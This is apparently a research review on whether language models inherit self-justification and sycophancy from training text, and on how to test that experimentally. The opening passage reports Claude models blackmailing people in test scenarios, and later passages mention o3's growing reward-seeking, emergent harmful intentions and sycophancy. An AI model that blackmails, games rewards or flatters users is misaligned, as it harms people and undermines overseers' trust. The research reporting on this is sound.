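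Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved because its earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation, they argue, it fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The success of the stories fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the researchers added good stories without removing any science fiction. In their first test of the stories, the comparison model also had no such training, rather than training on neutral stories of the same length. The researchers say that any stories about kind, ethical AI might have worked as well as the ones they wrote.

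In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a set of intended values, then fine-tuned them on identical example replies. The same fine-tuning could produce models with different values, depending on the earlier documents.

It is still unclear how far the effects of such training spread. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but still misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models did. Similarly, a model trained on flatmates' quarrels might stop defending its advice to Marta but go on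 defending its faulty code.

### Which character is answering?

The persona selection account, on which pretraining supplies many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, offers a reason why stories about AI could affect an assistant at all. Under this account, a training example teaches a model more than what to write in one situation. It is also evidence about the kind of character that would write it. In terms of probability,

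$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c),$$

where $c$ is a possible character for the Assistant, $x$ is a user's message and $y$ is the reply in the training data.

Suppose a base model gives a defensive Assistant a probability of 0.2 and an accountable one 0.8. It is then trained on a reply in which the Assistant blames the user after being told that its advice backfired. If the defensive character would write that reply with probability 0.6 and the accountable one with probability 0.05, the probability of the defensive character rises to 0.75. The model should then also make more excuses about failed code or a wrong date, even though the training example involved neither.

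Marks and colleagues cite several results that fit this pattern. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, and fine-tuning one to use outdated bird names can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Training on the same insecure code does not make the model malicious if the user's message explicitly asks for it, because a well-meaning assistant might also write it on request. By the same reasoning, training on excuses written on request, such as a lawyer's brief or a part in a play, should make the Assistant less defensive than training on unprompted ones.

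Evidence from inside models also supports this. Researchers have found an internal feature that is active when people in ordinary text are sycophantic, and strengthening it makes the Assistant sycophantic too. In a model's internal activity, the Assistant also lies close to helpful, professional human characters, in a region that already exists in base models. So the Assistant's manner may come less from flatmates complaining on Reddit than from consultants and customer service staff. Such people apologise a lot, which might be why GPT-5.1 so readily blamed the agent rather than the user in accounts of failed tasks.

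This flexibility is also a weakness, because the account can explain opposite behaviours after the fact. It can attribute an assistant's excuses to its resemblance to a defensive person, and its excessive apologies to its resemblance to a receptionist. The account makes a prediction about self-justification only if someone specifies in advance which characters the Assistant draws on and how those characters behave in the training text.

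Some model behaviour also looks unlike that of any character. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 saying that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect, then immediately saying it is correct. They think the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent character, but that defence could explain away almost any inhuman behaviour. They also doubt whether their account will hold as training after pretraining increases. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a blog post about superintelligent AI, objects more strongly that models trained to reason are doing something other than simulating a persona. Pretraining text explains little of the growth in o3's reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

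A model can also learn a behavior from descriptions of it. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Similarly, training on many articles claiming that chatbots never admit mistakes might produce a chatbot that never admits them. That tendency would come from descriptions of AI, not from people's habit of excusing themselves, which complicates the definition of inheritance.

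### From AI stories to human excuses

None of these experiments varied how often the people in a corpus justify themselves. Tice and colleagues varied how AI characters behaved, Kutasov and colleagues varied how such characters behaved and why, and Hu and colleagues varied how warmly political partisans wrote about "us" and how harshly about "them". Language models also wrote most of the added text. Experiments with such text can show that a certain kind of writing can produce a tendency, but not that existing human writing did.

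The results extend most easily to slanted accounts of groups and nations. Hu and colleagues used posts that people wrote about their own side, and further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media has made models more favourable to the Chinese government. In both cases, people wrote or commissioned the text to serve their own group, and the models took on its slant. A national history that leaves out a massacre could plausibly affect a model the same way, though neither experiment compared a full account with a selective one.

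The evidence is less direct for a model defending its own earlier answers. The studies by Tice and Kutasov suggest that stories about AI characters can change what an assistant does, so stories in which AI characters admit or hide their mistakes could well change how it treats its own. Whether excuses made by humans in the training text have a similar effect depends on how much the Assistant draws on human characters. It seems to do so to some extent, as when Claude refers to "our ancestors" to explain a craving for sugar, but nobody has measured how much of its defensiveness comes from human characters.

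The results are hardest to extend to the conversation in which Marta asks whether she was in the wrong, because there the user has something to justify and the Assistant is a listener. A model trained on many self-justifying accounts would learn to write Marta's side of the story, but its response to her may depend more on how people reply to such accounts in the training text. Training text with fewer excuses could still contain many replies from friends who accept them.

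## How can a study show that a distortion is systematic and inherited?

An experiment could vary how often people in the training text excuse themselves and keep everything else the same. It would have to show that the model's errors in judging quarrels consistently lean in one direction, since random errors would not be a slant the model could have inherited, and that this lean changes when the text does.

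### Errors that lean one way

To measure a lean, researchers usually give a model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and average the difference between its answers:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x_i) - f(x'_i)\big].$$

Here $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the two prompts in a pair, and $f$ turns the reply into a number, such as 1 if the model sides with Marta and 0 if it doesn't. Over many pairs, random errors roughly cancel out, while errors in the same direction add up. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to conversations. It compares how likely a biased answer is with and without an earlier message from a biased user.

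In most of their tests, Malberg and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers by the larger one, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. When they tested a program that picked options at random, its scores averaged about zero. But the division can hide the size of an effect, because a rise from 10% to 20% gets the same score as a rise from 40% to 80%. For verdicts on quarrels, a plain difference is easier to interpret.

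In an invented set of 1,000 quarrels, exactly one party to each, A or B, is at fault. Each party tells the story once. Both tellings contain the same facts, so a careful reader could work out who is at fault from either one. A model judges the teller innocent in 70% of A's tellings and 65% of B's. Either figure could be right on its own, but together they add up to 135%, and correct figures would add up to 100% because only one party in each quarrel is innocent.

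Since exactly one party is at fault, clearing B amounts to blaming A. The model therefore sides with A in 70% of cases when A tells the story but in only 35% when B does, which gives a bias score of 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. Each pair adds 1 to the sum if the model clears both tellers, −1 if it blames both, and 0 if it blames the same person twice. So

$$B = P(\text{clears both}) - P(\text{blames both}) = 0.35.$$

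The model must clear both tellers in at least 35% of pairs, and in more if it ever blames both, whereas a fair judge would never clear both.

ELEPHANT's score for paired retellings counts only the pairs in which the model clears both tellers, so it can't fully separate siding with the teller from guessing. A model that decided by coin toss would clear both tellers in 25% of pairs and blame both in another 25%, so the difference between the two rates would be zero. A study should therefore report both rates.

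*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports figures of this kind from 20 trials for each side of a question. With a "casual friend" prompt, the model agreed with one side on cats and dogs 100% of the time and with the other 95% of the time, for a score of 0.95. On remote work, the figures were 100% and 10%, so it mostly favored one side instead of agreeing with both. On the shape of the Earth, the score was zero because it always agreed with one side and never with the other. The score was negative on a question about goldfish, where the model never agreed with one side and agreed with the other only 58% of the time, so it often rejected both.

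A score of zero doesn't mean that a model judges well, since it could blame the wrong person every time, whoever was telling the story. It can also make large errors that happen to cancel out. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without details of race and gender. These details moved its answers by 3.85 logits on average, in one direction or the other. (A logit is a unit of log odds, and a shift of 3.85 would take a probability from 50% to 98%.)

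They then put a redacted version of each case into the same conversation and told the model to judge only that. The model no longer leaned detectably towards any group, but its answers differed by 7.25 logits, on average, from those it gave when it had never seen the redacted details. Someone who measured only the lean would have concluded that the redaction had worked.

### Three versions of the same events

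If the test shows a clear lean, researchers could check whether self-justifying text causes it by writing factual records of many small conflicts and building three training corpora. The first contains self-justifying accounts of the conflicts, the second contains neutral accounts padded to the same length, and the third contains unrelated text of that length instead. The rest of the corpus, the document order and all training settings stay the same. The test uses quarrels that appear in none of the corpora. The results below are invented.

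| Accounts of the conflicts in the corpus | Pairs in which the model clears both tellers |
|---|---|
| Self-justifying | 47% |
| Neutral | 36% |
| Absent | 35% |

The effect of framing is the difference between the self-justifying and neutral corpora, 47 − 36 = 11 points. The effect of content, or of training on any account of these conflicts, is 36 − 35 = 1 point. With only the self-justifying and absent corpora, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the 12-point gap came from the excuses. If the neutral corpus had given 46% instead, almost all of the gap would have come from content.

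The rate of side-taking is 35% even without any of these accounts, so most of the side-taking in this example must come from somewhere else, perhaps from excuses in the rest of the corpus. The experiment would show that self-justifying accounts can produce side-taking and how much this quantity of them adds, but it wouldn't explain the whole tendency.

To test human writing rather than model-written text, researchers could borrow Stillwell and Baumeister's method. They would ask some people to retell a factual story as one of the parties, and use retellings by people without a role as the neutral version. This would give them both human accounts and a record of the facts. They could probably afford only a few thousand retellings, which would be enough to further train an existing base model but too few to make up a noticeable share of a pretraining corpus.

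The accounts would have to be absent from the third corpus, which is hard to ensure. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that should teach a particular rule or fact. Removing sentences with words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, cut the largest model's accuracy on that rule from 86% to 54%, close to chance. Facts were much harder to remove. The researchers filtered out sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that named only one, but accuracy fell by only 3.2 points for the models trained on Wikipedia. Some answers improved, because a model that had not learned about Warsaw was more likely to pick Prague as the Czech capital.

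Excuses are probably more like facts in this respect, or worse, because a corpus without quarrels between flatmates still contains people's excuses to employers, spouses and courts.

### Seeds, intervals and a second test

Two training runs on the same corpus can give different results because the random seed changes the model's starting weights or the order of the data. Suppose the team trains five models on each corpus, and the results for each corpus have a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% confidence interval is then about 7 to 15 points for the framing effect and about −3 to 5 for the content effect. The team could conclude that framing matters, but couldn't tell whether content does.

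With only one model per corpus and 1,000 test pairs, the team could still calculate an interval of about 4 points either way for the framing effect, and it would look just as precise. But that interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test pairs, not for whether a second training run would give the same answer. Both Sindlinger and colleagues' study and the alignment pretraining experiments have this limitation.

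The team should then train all 15 models as assistants in the same way and repeat the test. If the framing effect shrank from 11 points to 2, the base models would have inherited a tendency that assistant training mostly removes, so users would see little of it. If the effect grew, fine-tuning would have brought out a latent bias, as the cross-tuning experiments suggest it can. The test should also score different behaviours separately, because a model might learn to write excuses for Marta but not to accept hers.

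### Tracing behaviour back to documents

A corpus experiment begins with a suspicion about some kind of text. Training-data attribution begins with a model's behaviour and ranks the training documents by how much they seem to have contributed to it. The best-known tools for this are influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if the model had trained without a particular document. Retraining once for every document would be impossibly expensive, so they use an approximation:

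$$I(z, q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z.$$

The vector $g_z$ describes how training on document $z$ would change the model's parameters, and $g_q$ describes the same for the answer $q$. If the two changes are similar, the document gets a high score. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse adjusts for how the same push moves the model further in some directions than in others. $H$ is far too large to compute for a language model, so each method approximates it differently.

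A single answer contains many things besides the behaviour being studied. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended violent revenge in a reply that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The training examples that most influenced this reply were largely about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The paper's method replaces the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. With this method, the researchers found examples about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

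They also compared it with two much cheaper shortcuts that use the same direction.

| Method | What it compares with the training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | A particular answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | A trait direction, using the effect of training on the example | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | A trait direction, using the activity on the example's reply minus the activity on the model's own reply | 142 seconds |
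| Plain projection | A trait direction, using only the activity on the example | 57 seconds |

Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by removing the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuning again. This reduced the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence worked best overall. The shortcuts did well when the training examples resembled the test, but badly when the training data was maths solutions with mistakes and the test measured evil replies. In that setting, plain projection sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. Yang and colleagues also used a projection to rank Olmo 3's training data, which is another reason to treat their ranking with caution.

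### Why a high score isn't proof

Sindlinger and colleagues had retrained their models without certain sentences, so they knew which ones the models needed for a given fact and could check whether influence functions found them. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, an average of only 19% named both places, and 66% named just one. A search for the source of a model's sympathy for Marta might similarly return every page about electricity bills, including Owen's.

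Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a document's score for a wrong sentence from its score for a nearly identical correct one, which mostly cancelled out the effect of the shared words. Researchers could score a similar contrast for a quarrel by subtracting the score for "You were in the wrong" from the score for "You weren't in the wrong".

A high-scoring document may also have little effect when researchers remove it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They deleted the highest-scoring examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their replies, then retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. Deleting and reweighting had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting had strong effects, much stronger than rewriting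 the same number of randomly chosen examples.

The scores were therefore useful for choosing where to intervene, but this doesn't show that the original replies had caused the behaviour. Similarly, rewriting Marta's page might make a model fairer even if her original page hadn't made it unfair. This is another reason to include the corpus without any accounts. If the results had been 35% for the self-justifying corpus, 24% for the neutral one and 35% for the one without accounts, the gap between the first two would still be 11 points, but it would mean that neutral accounts make a model fairer, not that excuses make it less fair.

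Deleting a document, changing its weight and replacing it are different experiments, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns against using an estimate of one's effect as evidence about another. It describes a 2025 study in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues traced toxic outputs to pretraining documents. Dropping the highest-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Common function words and odd words in harmless text had received high scores along with toxic passages. Once the researchers separated these and acted on individual words instead of whole documents, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

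For self-justification, attribution would be most useful for choosing which accounts to rewrite. The retraining would then supply the evidence of cause.

### Judges and disputed facts

Even a good corpus experiment can mislead if the test is faulty. Verdicts of "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong" need no judge, but open-ended replies do, and model judges make mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for a judge's errors using a sample of replies that people have also labelled. Applied to side-taking, the sample gives the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of side-taking replies that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of fair replies that it doesn't flag. If the judge flags a share $\hat{p}$ of all replies, the corrected rate is

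$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 48% of replies, the rate corrected for the judge's errors is 30%. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the human-labelled sample, and they tested the method on Chatbot Arena.

Correcting for a judge's errors can make an estimate worse if the judge errs differently on different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judges were much better at grading biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B than from Gemma 3 12B. Using one calibration for both models could produce a confident estimate of their difference that had the wrong sign. In the corpus experiment, a model trained on excuses might write in a style that makes side-taking easier or harder for the judge to spot, so people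 would have to label replies from models trained on each of the three corpora.

An easier check is to use several judges. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), for example, has four models score the same 300 conversations. Disagreement would reveal a problem, but judges trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right.

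Christian and Mazor's sycophancy test can detect bias without establishing who was at fault, which nobody knows for certain in most real quarrels. It uses 60 disputes in which each party presents the same set of facts, and measures whether the model's verdict changes with the teller. The researchers read the verdict directly from the probabilities of the possible answers, so they don't need a model judge. If the verdict depends on who is asking, the model is biased. But a model that always blames the tenant, whoever is asking, would pass. *CogBias* (2026) avoids disputed facts by using only tasks with correct answers that a program can compute, which excludes nearly every quarrel.

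### Famous experiments, wording and refusals

Language models are trained on text that describes the experiments researchers try on them. In an experiment by Solomon Asch, people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer, and often went along with the group. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated this on language models, with and without naming the experiment in the prompt, and with either the textbook lines or invented strings of symbols. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials with lines but only 4% with symbols. That looks more like recall of Asch's experiment than giving in to a group. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but it conformed in 83% of trials with lines when the prompt did, even without being described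 as agreeable.

Tests of self-justification could use the same design. The essay experiment on cognitive dissonance, for instance, could be about an invented politician, with a prompt that doesn't resemble the standard wording. Quarrels from Reddit need similar care, because the training data may contain both the post and the verdict. New material may also end up in the training data of later models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on passages that researchers had written from scratch for a 2023 study, and the newer models' training data could have included them.

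Small changes of wording can also reverse a result. SycEval's published results suggested that models give in more often when the user objects before they answer than after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the early version of the two mildest kinds of objection also named a specific answer, while the late version didn't. When they added a named answer to the late version, the difference reversed in three of the five combinations of model and question format they tested. They also sampled 20 replies to each question. A model that gives in one time in five can appear never to give in if researchers take only its most probable answer.

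Changing one feature at a time, as Gupta and colleagues did, is the best remedy when researchers know which feature to suspect. Otherwise, they can use many wordings. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) analyzes more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models to prompts that a program generated from 220 scenarios by psychologists. Using many wordings averages out the quirks of any one, but it wouldn't have revealed SycEval's problem, which was built into the template. Varying the wording also helps test claims that a model resembles people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers to moral scenarios no longer consistently matched people's once the researchers reworded the scenarios.

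Refusals can bias a comparison because models don't refuse at random. In another of Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between two groups. In one version, it refused 24% of the time with no assigned personality and about 2% of the time with one. Bose counted refusals as a separate outcome after fixing a program that had treated them as unreadable output because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes. Missing answers can also make a model look fair. The smallest Llama model tested by Malberg and colleagues had surprisingly little bias on average but failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests.

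In the corpus experiment, suppose the model trained on self-justifying accounts refuses to judge 100 of 1,000 pairs and clears both tellers in 423 of the other 900. That is 47% of the pairs it judged, but its rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 42% to 52%, depending on how it would have judged the 100 it refused. If the model trained on neutral accounts also refused 100 pairs, its rate could be anywhere from 32% to 42%. The ranges meet at 42%, so refusals alone could account for the whole framing effect.

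### Base models and borrowed text

Base models often don't answer questions, so a low rate of excuses could just mean that the model didn't follow the format. Instead of asking questions, Sindlinger and colleagues compare the probabilities of two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Researchers could compare "He was in the wrong" with "I was in the wrong" after Marta's account of the quarrel. They would have to subtract the result of the same comparison after a neutral account, because one sentence may be more common than the other in any context.

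This measures how the model predicts Marta will continue, which isn't the same as what it would advise her. But this measure works at every stage of training, so researchers can use the same one throughout, unlike in *Instructed to Bias*.

Finally, a test of whether a model defends its own advice needs advice that the model wrote. In the corpus experiment, models trained on different corpora would give Marta different advice, some of it easier to defend. Researchers can account for this by subtracting each model's rating of its advice in a new conversation from its rating of the same advice in the original one, as Khullar and colleagues did with code. They would still need to match the advice for quality, because a model's bias toward its own work can be larger when the work is bad.
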